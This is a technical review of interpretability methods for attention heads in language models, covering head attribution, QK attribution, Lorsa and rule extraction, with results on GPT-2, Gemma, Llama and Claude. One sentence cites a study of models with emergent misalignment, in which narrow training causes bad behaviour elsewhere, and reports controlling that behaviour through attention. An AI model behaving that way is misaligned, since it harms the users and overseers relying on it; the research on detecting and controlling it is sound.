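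2. It multiplies the encoder vector with the decoder vectors of features in earlier layers. Those with a z-score above 3 pass on the tokens from their own descriptions as further candidates.
3. It runs each candidate through the model alone and keeps only those that activate the feature.

The second step can find tokens that the first one misses. For the layer 20 feature that fires on forms of "all", the embeddings gave only irrelevant candidates. But that feature is strongly connected to a layer 18 feature, for which the embeddings correctly gave "All", "all" and "ALL".

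The third step removes false candidates, but it can also remove real ones. L3F9607 fires on plotting code that uses the Python library matplotlib, and an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted" contributes strongly to it. Neither word activates L3F9607 on its own, so WeightLens rejects both. It keeps "receptor", which activates L3F9607 but is only part of what the feature responds to.

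WeightLens found at least one valid token for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. For the Gemma features it could describe, its average clarity was 0.63, compared with 0.50 for MaxAct\*. Its purity was lower (0.54 versus 0.67), as would be expected if many of these features also respond to context.

### Adding WeightLens to CircuitLens

When Golimblevskaia and colleagues add the WeightLens tokens to CircuitLens descriptions from the small dataset, average clarity rises from 0.43 to 0.51, responsiveness from 0.52 to 0.58 and purity from 0.45 to 0.49. The combined descriptions have higher clarity than MaxAct\* in eight of ten layers, but still have lower responsiveness and purity in every layer except layer 15. There are no results for adding the tokens to the stronger version of CircuitLens.

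The choice of features may exaggerate the benefit. In layers 4, 10, 15 and 23, the baselines score almost the same in the CircuitLens comparison as in the WeightLens one, while in the other six layers they score lower. This suggests that, in those four layers, the CircuitLens comparison used only features with WeightLens descriptions, which would also explain why layer 15 scores so well by every method. Adding WeightLens raises clarity by an average of 0.13 in those four layers and only 0.04 in the others. Methods can still be compared fairly within a layer, but scores may not be comparable across layers.

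There doesn't seem to be an independent evaluation of CircuitLens or WeightLens yet. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes both methods. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) applies FADE to cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, but it generates the descriptions from 40 top-activating examples per feature. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because it uses newer models, with GPT-5.2 as the explainer and GPT-5-mini as the judge.

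### Which features need attention-based explanations

The features that WeightLens can't describe, about two thirds of those in Gemma, are the main candidates for an explanation based on attention. Not all of them will depend on earlier tokens. Some may respond to a token that WeightLens didn't propose, or to a word that the model splits into several tokens. A feature that passes the check may still depend partly on context, as L3F9607 does.

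Neuronpedia's descriptions also score poorly on the features that WeightLens can't describe. Head attribution should help most with these features, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues don't report CircuitLens scores for them separately. The layer averages mix them with token-based features, so we can't tell from those averages whether CircuitLens improves the descriptions that most need it.

In Gemma and Llama, token-based features are least common in the middle layers. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* applies a different weight-based test to Gemma SAEs, counting features that promote a coherent set of output tokens. About 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B pass, again with the fewest in the middle layers. The percentage depends on the cut-offs, but the pattern across layers is fairly stable. Features in the middle layers also interact most strongly with the next layer's QK circuits,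 which suggests that many of them help direct attention instead of representing a particular word.

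## What does it tell us that a particular head drives a feature?

Head attribution identifies a head by its layer and number, which alone don't show what the head does. For the "board" feature, naming the main head was informative because researchers already knew that head performed induction. Most heads have no such description, and researchers who have looked closely at a head have usually found that it does several things.

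### The heads of GPT-2 Small

Kissane and colleagues tried to describe all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. Using an SAE for every attention layer and their weight-based score, they found the ten features attributed most strongly to each head and looked for a common theme. This works only if people can understand the features. In a random sample of 30 features per layer, Kissane and colleagues could interpret 80% on average.

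Across the models they studied, three families of features kept appearing:

- Induction features, such as the one for "board".
- Local context features, which track something about the current sentence, for example that it is a question.
- High-level context features, which track what the text is about, for example pets.

All three carry forward information from earlier tokens, as one would expect from attention. Kissane and colleagues don't think the list is complete. In GPT-2 Small they also found features for repeated tokens, names and succession. One succession feature predicts "17" after "aged 16 to".

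A head's layer is a rough guide to the kind of features it writes. Heads in the first four layers mostly write features for single tokens and pairs of tokens. From there to layer 9, the features become more abstract and include ones for phrases that give reasons or describe time and distance. The last layer mainly makes grammatical adjustments.

The top ten features were all closely related for only 14 heads, so Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic. That estimate could be too low, because a head whose top ten features are related may have other roles that appear only in lower-ranked features. It could also be too high, because a head whose features look unrelated may have one general role that the reader didn't recognise.

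They hypothesized from the top features of head 10.2 (head 2 of layer 10, counting both from zero) that it has two jobs, copying a digit from earlier in the text and completing web addresses. To check this without SAEs, they wrote test prompts for each job and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 hurt performance on both jobs more than removing any other head in the layer. If attribution shows that 10.2 is the main driver of a feature, a researcher still has to find out whether it was doing one of these jobs or a third.

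### Two kinds of induction head

Even a well-known role can be too coarse a description of what a head does. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, and it wasn't clear why a model would need both. The top features of 5.1 fired mostly where at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage. For example, if "ABC" had appeared earlier, a later "AB" led to "C". Kissane and colleagues call this long-prefix induction. Head 5.5 mostly needed only one matching token.

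They tested the difference by measuring how strongly each head attended to the token that induction would predict. On random repeated sequences, head 5.5 gave that token about 0.7 of its attention when only one token matched. Head 5.1 gave it less than 0.3 when one token matched, but over 0.7 when the match was longer.

The second test used examples of long-prefix induction from real text, with one of the earlier matching tokens replaced by a random one so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Because the test changes the input and measures the heads directly, it is much stronger evidence than the feature descriptions that suggested the idea.

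Knowing which of these two heads drives the feature can provide information that the input pattern leaves out. If it is head 5.1, a researcher can infer that a longer match was probably necessary.

In other cases, researchers know the heads and their roles but not what information the heads pass on. Earlier research traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary arrived, John handed the keys to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Induction heads send a signal about the position of the repeated name, but the researchers couldn't tell what kind of position the signal described.

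Kissane and colleagues found three features in layer 5 that mattered for the task and suggested that the signal records whether the repeated name came before or after "and". To test this, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. When they changed all the names and added filler text in two places, the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, relative to removing the outputs entirely. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. The list of heads was the same throughout, and the researchers needed the features to learn what those heads were sending.

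### A feature with no main head

The survey of GPT-2 Small covered the features most closely tied to single heads, so it would tend to miss features that many heads write together. Neuronpedia lists the weight-based scores for one of these, feature 19726 in layer 9. It strongly promotes "cluster", "clusters" and "clustered" and is active on only 0.004% of tokens. Its meaning seems about as narrow as that of "board".

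Its largest score is 0.23, for head 6. Heads 9, 2 and 0 follow with 0.16, 0.11 and 0.10, and the other eight have between 0.02 and 0.06 each. If all twelve heads contributed equally, each would have 0.08. The top four scores add up to 0.6, the score that Kissane and colleagues required of a single head when they selected their induction features.

The attributions on a particular text could be more concentrated than these scores. But if they are similarly spread out, "head 6 drives this feature" would mean only that head 6 contributes more than any other head.

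### HeadVis and the line width head

Kissane and colleagues inferred what heads do from the features those heads write. HeadVis, which Luger and colleagues built at Anthropic, starts instead from the heads' behaviour on a wide range of text. A user can sort heads by measures such as how much induction they perform, then see where a head attends in example texts and which features are involved. Neuronpedia now offers HeadVis for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

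One of the heads that Luger and colleagues examined in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an early-layer head that already had a known role. It helps the model work out the width of a line of text by attending from one newline to a previous one. On ordinary text it also did two other things:

- The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from the second to the first.
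- It does the same with long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples they saw. To check whether the behaviours also looked different inside the head, they took the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest and recorded the query vector, key vector and output for each pair. The output is what the head copied, scaled by the attention weight. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three kinds of vector.

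This kind of head would add the same element to the CircuitLens contribution sets for a split year and a two-token word, because in both cases the source is one token back. Clustering could then group years with word fragments unless their upstream features differ enough.

Knowing all three behaviours was still not enough to predict when the head would act. When Luger and colleagues attributed the head's attention to features, the results paired "current token is 1" with a feature for the three-digit ending, which suggested that the rule covered every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried years one at a time in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986.

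An attribution divides a feature's activation on one text among attention heads, so more attributions on texts where the head was active won't show where its activity stops. Finding the limit at 1986 required testing later years.

### The answer selection head

Luger and colleagues also re-examined a head that earlier work had found to select the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. PCA showed one continuous cloud with no clusters.

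Its attributions were more informative. The head always copied content from the token it attended to. How it chose that token varied, but it generally matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce such content. It did this in multiple-choice questions, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues describe the head's general role as helping the model repeat earlier context by identifying which entity the model is about to mention.

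Each case involved completely different features. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions never appeared together with the key feature for sentiment. This could mean that the head has many separate roles that happen to look alike. Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the weights that form the head's keys, and looked for other features that pointed in a similar direction after passing through the same weights. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other kinds of text. These features were almost at right angles to one another in the residual stream, so their similarity came from the head's weights. When they did the same for a feature about years in the line width head, the closest features were all about years.

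Their best guess is that the answer selection head has a single role, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is too vague to test on every text. This case also makes the 90% estimate for GPT-2 Small less certain, because someone who read ten of this head's features and found quizzes, sentiment and dialogue might well have called it polysemantic.

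### Why clusters are only a starting point

Luger and colleagues use PCA to suggest hypotheses, and say that it isn't a test. The plot shows only the few directions with the most variation. Two groups can be far apart in those directions even though the difference has no effect on the head's attention. Two real behaviours can also overlap in the plot and separate only in directions that PCA left out. The single cloud for the answer selection head is therefore weak evidence that the head has one role.

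Another limit is that the plot includes only the token pairs with the largest outputs, so it might not show a behaviour that the head performs often but weakly.

For the line width head, the clusters agree with independent evidence from the attention patterns, and Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. They hope someone will test this properly by building three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and checking that together they reproduce the original head's output.

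### Is the head the wrong unit?

If one head has many jobs and one feature depends on many heads, it may be a mistake to explain features in terms of heads at all. These two problems affect attribution differently.

An attribution can be correct even if the head is polysemantic. A head can write in many directions and, as Luger and colleagues point out, can keep unrelated behaviours separate without help from other heads. An MLP neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings. Head attribution counts only the part of a head's output that affects the feature in question, so the head's usual label can be unrelated to that feature without making its share wrong.

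The second problem is attention superposition, the hypothesis that a layer carries out more attention behaviours than it has heads, by spreading each behaviour over several heads. If this is common, one head's contribution may be a fragment that makes no sense on its own.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this with multi-token transcoders, whose features can each combine the attention patterns of several heads. They also trained a version that limited each feature to a single head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and more of its features attended between apparently unrelated tokens. The restriction should make the transcoder somewhat worse anyway, so the evidence is the size of the gap. Jermyn and colleagues call it a moderate update towards attention superposition and ask readers to treat their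 results as preliminary.

They also found signs that behaviours span more than one layer. An SAE trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) gives a more direct example of sharing between heads. It splits the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. A piece can extend across all the heads in a layer. In one layer, several heads attend to the previous token, though a conventional analysis would call only one of them the previous-token head, because it puts about 60% of its attention there. Ablating one query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them, while ablating other query pieces had almost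 no effect.

There is weak evidence that these heads read different information from the previous token. If so, a feature that depends on that token might be attributed to several heads because each supplies a different part of the information that activates it.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't call this superposition, because a layer can share work between heads without performing more behaviours than it has heads. A month later, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real large language model. They want an example that is hard to understand from any one head but clear when several are viewed together. Previous-token attention probably wouldn't qualify, because it is easy to see in a single head.

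### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the heads with better units. Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, is a substitute for an attention layer that learns to predict the original layer's output from the same input, much as a transcoder does for an MLP layer. It has thousands of heads, each of which reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back.

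Because a Lorsa head reads only one direction, its activation at position $t$ is a single number:

$$z_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,(w_v\cdot x_s)$$

Here $w_v$ is the direction the head reads and $A_{t,s}$ is its attention pattern. The head then adds $z_t$ times its output direction to the layer's output. At each token, only the heads with the largest activations add anything. Each term of the sum is one source token's contribution to $z_t$, so a researcher can interpret a Lorsa head like a feature, by collecting texts where $z_t$ is high and seeing which earlier tokens were responsible.

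He and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of two models:

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active on each token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate Lorsa QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Original parameters | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Lorsa parameters | 18 million | 512 million |

Many of the resulting heads have narrow roles. One in Pythia performs induction only for "you" and draws almost equally on two of the original induction heads. In Llama, the prompt "36+62=" activates three Lorsa heads for each number. For the first number, one responds to values from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three.

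He et al. also calculated how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of each Lorsa head in Pythia. About half needed one, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. Elsewhere they say that about 25% of Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads. This figure may include only those that need at least three.

### How interpretable and accurate Lorsa is

He and colleagues measured interpretability with the explain-and-predict method that OpenAI introduced for neurons. GPT-4o described a Lorsa head from eight of the texts that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict the head's activations on four other strongly activating texts and four random ones. They repeated this for the source-token shares. For comparison, they ran the same tests on features from attention SAEs of equal size, using 100 heads or features for each group.

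That gave 24 comparisons over Pythia's 12 layers. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. Its heads are therefore about as easy to describe as SAE features. The test doesn't measure whether Lorsa computes its output the same way as the original layer.

There are reasons to doubt that it does. In one comparison of training set-ups, Lorsa left 11% to 12% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. Its error is generally higher than that of an SAE on the same layer, although the SAE has an easier task because it receives the output it has to reconstruct. Lorsa also learns its own attention patterns. When He and colleagues forced it to keep the original QK weights, the unexplained variance rose from 11.3% to 12.4%. A source token that matters to a Lorsa head may therefore not be one the original heads used,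 so a researcher would have to check this in the model itself.

Lorsa heads aren't fully separate either. He et al. also tried to simplify the QK circuits, but accuracy fell sharply when the circuits were smaller than the original ones. So they kept the circuits at full size and had groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share one. The heads in a group attend to the same tokens and differ only in what they copy, and in some groups their roles have no clear connection.

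Most of the Lorsa heads were also inactive, which wastes much of the computation. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that attention outputs effectively use only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. This probably explains the inactive heads, since heads that start in random directions may point largely into unused dimensions. Starting them in the directions that the original heads use greatly reduced the number of inactive heads and improved accuracy. The researchers say they haven't established exactly how the unused dimensions cause the problem.

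Lorsa has since become part of larger attribution tools. OpenMOSS, the group at Fudan University behind it, released a version for the model Qwen3-1.7B in April 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes the site's graphs, which combine Lorsa heads with transcoder features and show which features made each head attend where it did.

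Luger and colleagues have a more basic objection, which also applies to attention SAEs and multi-token transcoders. All these methods let each unit write in only one direction, so they split any behaviour that copies many kinds of information. Pythia's Lorsa heads include separate ones for induction on "you", on "ve" and on last names, although a single description of induction might cover them all. These methods would probably split the answer selection head in the same way. Luger and colleagues suggest trying the methods first on a few early heads that people already understand. For the line width head, they expect a good decomposition to produce three units, one each for years, split words and newlines.

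## Why did the head attend to that token?

Head attribution treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can show what a head copied from a token but not why the head attended to that token. Jermyn and colleagues called this the biggest remaining question about attention. Many methods still don't address it. *DifFRACT* (2026), for instance, traces circuits in an image generator by storing the attention weights from one run and treating them as constants.

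### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A head first gives each available token a score, then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Leaving out a scaling constant, the score is

$$\text{score}_{t,s}=x_t^\top W_{QK}\,x_s$$

Here $x_t$ is the residual stream at the token the head attends from (the query side), $x_s$ is the residual stream at a token it could attend to (the key side), and $W_{QK}$ combines the two matrices of the QK circuit. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each residual stream when the other is held fixed.

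Kamath and colleagues use this to explain the score. They train an SAE on the residual stream of each layer, replace both residual streams with sums of SAE features and multiply out:

$$\text{score}_{t,s}=\sum_{j,k}a_j(x_t)\,a_k(x_s)\,\big(d_j^\top W_{QK}\,d_k\big)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

where $a$ is a feature's activation and $d$ its decoder vector. Each term of the sum belongs to one feature on the query side and one on the key side. The bracket depends only on the weights and measures how well the two features match for this head. Kamath and colleagues call the result QK attribution.

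In the earlier two-head example, head A gave the first token a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 0.2, which requires the first token's score to be about 1.39 higher. If a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3, and their bracket is 0.3, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.3 = 1.8 to the score. A single pair like this at the first token could explain the whole difference.

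With 50 active features at each position, a head has 2,500 feature pairs for every two tokens, so Kamath and colleagues sort the pairs by size and read the largest. The error terms contain whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The bias terms can be informative because a bias is the same on every text. If the query-side bias matches features for names, the head tends to attend to names whatever the current token is.

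Normalisation needs the same fixed divisor as in head attribution. Position is harder to handle because many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an amount that depends on token position. The score therefore also depends on information that isn't in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues say the method can be extended to such models but describe only the simpler case.

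### Head loadings

QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of tokens, so a researcher first has to know which head and which tokens to look at. Kamath and colleagues find them with head loadings, which measure how much of the link between two features each head carries. If feature $j$ is active at source token $s$ and feature $i$ is active one layer later at token $t$, the loading of head $h$ is

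$$a_j\,a_i\,\big(d_i^\top W^h_{OV}\,d_j\big)\,A^h_{t,s}$$

This resembles the head attribution formula, but it includes only one feature from the source token and uses the later feature's decoder vector instead of its encoder vector. Kamath and colleagues treat an SAE's encoder only as a tool for finding which features are active. The loadings therefore don't add up to the later feature's activation, but they are still useful for comparing the heads on one link, since $a_i$ multiplies all of them equally.

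The formula works only if no path between the two features passes through more than one head, which is why Kamath and colleagues place features at every layer. Several heads in the same layer can still connect the two features, but each has its own term in the formula.

They tried three ways of adding these features: multi-token transcoders, SAEs on the attention outputs and SAEs on the residual stream. With the first two, errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the attributions, so they chose the third. Its disadvantage is that links through MLP layers are no longer linear, and an explanation of such a link may hold only for the prompt being studied.

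### "Aunt Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An attribution graph with frozen attention shows a strong link from the first "Sally" to the prediction. Kamath and colleagues point out that it explains little to say the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally".

In the heads with the highest loadings on this link, some feature pairs raised the score of any name, and others raised the score of names of aunts and uncles in particular. The second kind requires "Sally" to carry the information that it is an aunt's name. Earlier heads had added that information by attending from "Sally" back to "Aunt", mainly because a query feature for first names matched a key feature for titles that precede a name.

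To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed the strength of the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, computed their attention scores. The information available for copying stayed the same. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead, which is good evidence that the features directed the attention. The researchers suspect that they had to change so many heads because other heads compensate.

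CircuitLens would probably reduce this text to "Sally [...] Aunt", which has the same gap as the pattern for the "board" feature. It omits the first "Aunt", which distinguishes "Sally" from other names. QK attribution recovers this information as a feature at "Sally".

Several kinds of match can also contribute at once. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends in "Aunt Mary", a query feature for "Mary" matches a key feature for the token after "Mary", and the aunt and uncle features in the query and key match each other. The crossed pairs, such as "Mary" with the aunt and uncle feature, contribute little. So a phrase such as "attends to aunts" would describe only part of what the heads respond to.

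Kamath and colleagues left position out of this analysis. If a text mentioned several aunts, the distance between the tokens would probably matter too.

Another case from Kamath and colleagues shows that the query side can determine whether a head acts at all. Haiku completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (large), using a small group of heads that turn the idea of small into the idea of large. When they suppressed "opposite" features on the query side, the model began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a few heads turn "large" into "small". The features behind one head's query include several for large quantities, one for comparisons and one for opposition or contrast.

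### Choosing the right answer

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, almost everything of interest is in which token it attends to. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The frozen-attention graph linked the "B" in the list to the answer "B", but didn't show why the model chose B over A or C.

Kamath and colleagues used QK attribution to find a "correct answer" feature on the key side, at the tokens of option B. This feature matched a query feature that is active when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. It also matched the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in other contexts too. The researchers then weakened the "correct answer" feature at option B and, in two variants, strengthened it at A or C. The effects on the model's answer supported this mechanism. But they couldn't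 work out how the model identifies the correct answer, because large error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

Even the strongest positive match doesn't guarantee that the head attends to the token, since other feature pairs can outweigh it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes multiple-choice questions that follow a statement of harmful intent. Haiku often answers these incorrectly, although the "correct answer" feature is still usually more active on the right option. That match is still positive, but features for refusal and for detected harm match negatively in the same heads and lower the right option's score.

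A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that models can't rely on this mechanism alone. A token can carry information only about itself and what comes before it, so if the options come before the question, nothing at an option's tokens can mark it as correct. Some Llama 3 models still do well on such prompts. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 98.6% on one set of easy questions with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. In three combinations of model and subject, nearly the same heads contributed most to the right answer in both orders.

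The argument about order is correct, so there must be a second mechanism for options that come first. The evidence from the heads is weaker because, as the post acknowledges, two mechanisms can use the same heads with different features. Luger and colleagues found this in Haiku's answer selection head, where completely different features drove the attention in a quiz and in a dialogue. Someone would have to run QK attribution on both kinds of prompt to find out whether Llama does the same.

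In a third case, the judgement appears to happen in the attention itself. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found "concordance heads", which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance heads", which do so when they don't. They had expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare the colours. The heads read mostly generic information from "banana" in both cases, so the different answers came from which heads attended there.

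To test this, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed from yes to no. The same heads helped to check the sum 18+5=23. In that case, the query feature was for numbers spaced five apart, and it matched the "5". They found no clear sign that the model had added 18 and 5 first.

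Changing attention scores may also be a practical way to control a model. Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues' *Feature-Resolved Attention* splits attention into contributions from features and tests the method on models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour elsewhere. Intervening in the QK circuit gave close to 40% more control over this behaviour than conventional steering.

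### Why a token can win because others lost

QK attribution explains a token's score, but a head's output depends on its attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens:

$$A_{t,s}=\frac{e^{\text{score}_{t,s}}}{\sum_{r\le t}e^{\text{score}_{t,r}}}$$

Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, with scores of 0, −3 and −3. The first token receives 91% of the attention, although nothing raised its score above zero. This is due to the feature pairs that lowered the other two scores, so the first token's own feature pairs can't explain it.

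Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method gives the negative contributions at every position, but a person has to search through them. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by scoring A higher. So far they have studied only one pair of tokens at a time, which can't reveal such a rule.

One of the heads the researchers examined in Haiku seems to work largely by lowering attention scores. At first, they could tell only that it mostly attends between places, people and teams. In a text about basketball, it attended to the player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. This suggested that the head avoids attending between things that belong together.

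They tested the idea on 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all were in one country, when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

To see how this works, Luger and colleagues used the head's weights to compute query vectors for countries and key vectors for cities, then subtracted each group's average. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of foreign cities. In the residual stream, before the QK circuit, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the circuit turns a positive similarity into a negative one.

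The foreign city therefore stands out because the head penalises the other four. There may still be a positive reason to attend to cities in general, which subtracting the averages would hide. But a list of feature pairs for the foreign city alone would contain little about the country in the sentence.

### The word "a" in a text about Zambia

On ordinary text, the same head was much harder to understand. Some of its examples weren't about places, and others had no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think the rule they found is only part of what the head does with places.

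In one example, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh", with an attention weight of 0.87. QK attribution revealed a connection that was not obvious from the words. The largest positive pair was a feature for Ivory Coast on the query side and a feature for Zambia on the key side. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country it mentioned.

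Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names:

| Name in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| The other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The low weights for Zambia and Lusaka support the idea that the head avoids attending between things that belong together. But 0.27 is also far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries can't be the whole reason. Something specific to Ivory Coast, or to the way its name fits the sentence, probably matters too.

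To find out why a Zambia feature was active at "a", the researchers looked for a head that had attended from "a" to an earlier word about Zambia. The only such word was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head attended from "a" to that word and wrote at "a" the same Zambia features that the later head read.

This is a problem for masked input patterns. If this head made a large contribution to some feature at "Ivory", the pattern would be "a [...] Ivory". "Chikumbuso" would be masked out unless another head had copied from it directly to "Ivory". The explainer model might well report that the feature responds to "a", especially since its instructions direct it to small words such as articles. A simple improvement would be to add the names of the strongest features at each source token, though CircuitLens would need an SAE on the residual stream to do this.

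### Rules for attention features

The methods so far explain the attention on one text at a time. Friedman and colleagues instead try to describe a feature with rules that apply to any text. They trained a separate SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 Small and used an existing SAE on the residual stream for the inputs. An output feature depends on two quantities:

- The value score of an input feature, which is positive if copying that feature raises the output feature and negative if it lowers it.
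- The attention score of a query feature and a key feature, which is the bracket from QK attribution.

From these they define three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule says that the output feature fires if one thing appears earlier in the text and another appears now. In their illustration, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule says that some earlier word prevents this. "Montreal" followed later by "speaks" suppresses "English". The word that interferes is a distractor.
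- A counting rule says that the outcome depends on how often something appears, or on whether it appears more often than something else.

The residual-stream SAE has 24,576 features, so a single head has about 600 million possible pairs of input and query features. Friedman and colleagues reduce these to 10,000 by taking the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each one, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They then rank the pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how much the output feature's activation would change, calculated on a small set of texts, if the pair's contribution to the attention score changed slightly.

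A feature is predicted to be active at a token if any of its skip-gram rules matches there. The rules are then scored on precision (how many of the predicted activations are real) and recall (how many of the real activations the rules predict). For most features, about 100 rules gave a good description, but features in later layers needed more rules and still scored lower. Ranking the rules by their effect on activation made it possible to predict more of the real activations with fewer rules, but it also produced more false predictions.

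The test is fairly easy to pass. Half the examples are the texts that activate the feature most, and the other half are random texts that don't activate it. Few of the random texts will resemble the active ones, so a rule that is much too broad can still look precise. A hundred alternatives joined by "or" is also a long description, although many of them may be variations on one idea, such as different words for vehicles.

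Head attribution can express skip-gram rules because masking keeps both parts of the rule, the source token and the activating token. Masking loses absence rules, as the feature for the ends of web addresses shows. Its value score is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", so copying "twitter" has almost no effect on the feature. But "twitter" has the higher attention score (0.097 compared with 0.079), so its presence reduces the attention on "://".

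Suppose both input features have an activation of 1, and "twitter" lowers the weight on "://" from 0.8 to 0.3 and receives 0.5 itself. The contribution of "://" falls from 0.095 to 0.036, while the share of "twitter" is only −0.0035. In total, "twitter" reduces the activation by about 0.063, and its own share accounts for less than 6% of that. Keeping negative shares in the input pattern would therefore not be enough, because this one is too small to notice.

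Absence rules seem to be common. Friedman and colleagues say in one place that over a fourth of first-layer features have a distractor, and in another that over a third do. The proportion rises in later layers, and most features overall have one. Distractors were present in 5% to 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule. The researchers confirmed the effect in the first layer by adding copies of a distracting word to the start of matching texts. Activation fell as they added more copies.

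Counting rules are a partial exception. One feature in GPT-2 Small's first layer is usually more active when "games" appears several times. Head attribution would give each "games" a positive share, so the word could appear in the pattern, but nothing would show that the number of copies mattered. Each copy's share may even shrink as the activation rises. If one "games" receives 20% of the attention and three more appear with the same score, each of the four receives 12.5%. Together they receive 50%, so they raise the feature more than a single copy did, but each is less likely to pass a cut-off for large shares. Friedman and colleagues found only a few counting rules and have no automatic way to extract them.

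Their extraction also assumes that the feature a head copies from a token is the one that made the head attend to that token. They acknowledge that this often isn't true, for example when a head copies the meaning of the previous word but attends to that word because of its position. Induction is another likely exception, since the head copies one token but attends to it because of the token before it.

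### Explaining attention without an SAE

Any method based on SAE features misses what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Jermyn and colleagues instead tried to learn features directly from the queries and keys, pairing each query feature with exactly one key feature. When each feature was a single direction, they couldn't reproduce the real attention patterns closely without using too many features at once. Nearly all of the contribution came from about a thousand induction features. They suspected that many attention patterns can't be reduced to a manageable number of single directions.

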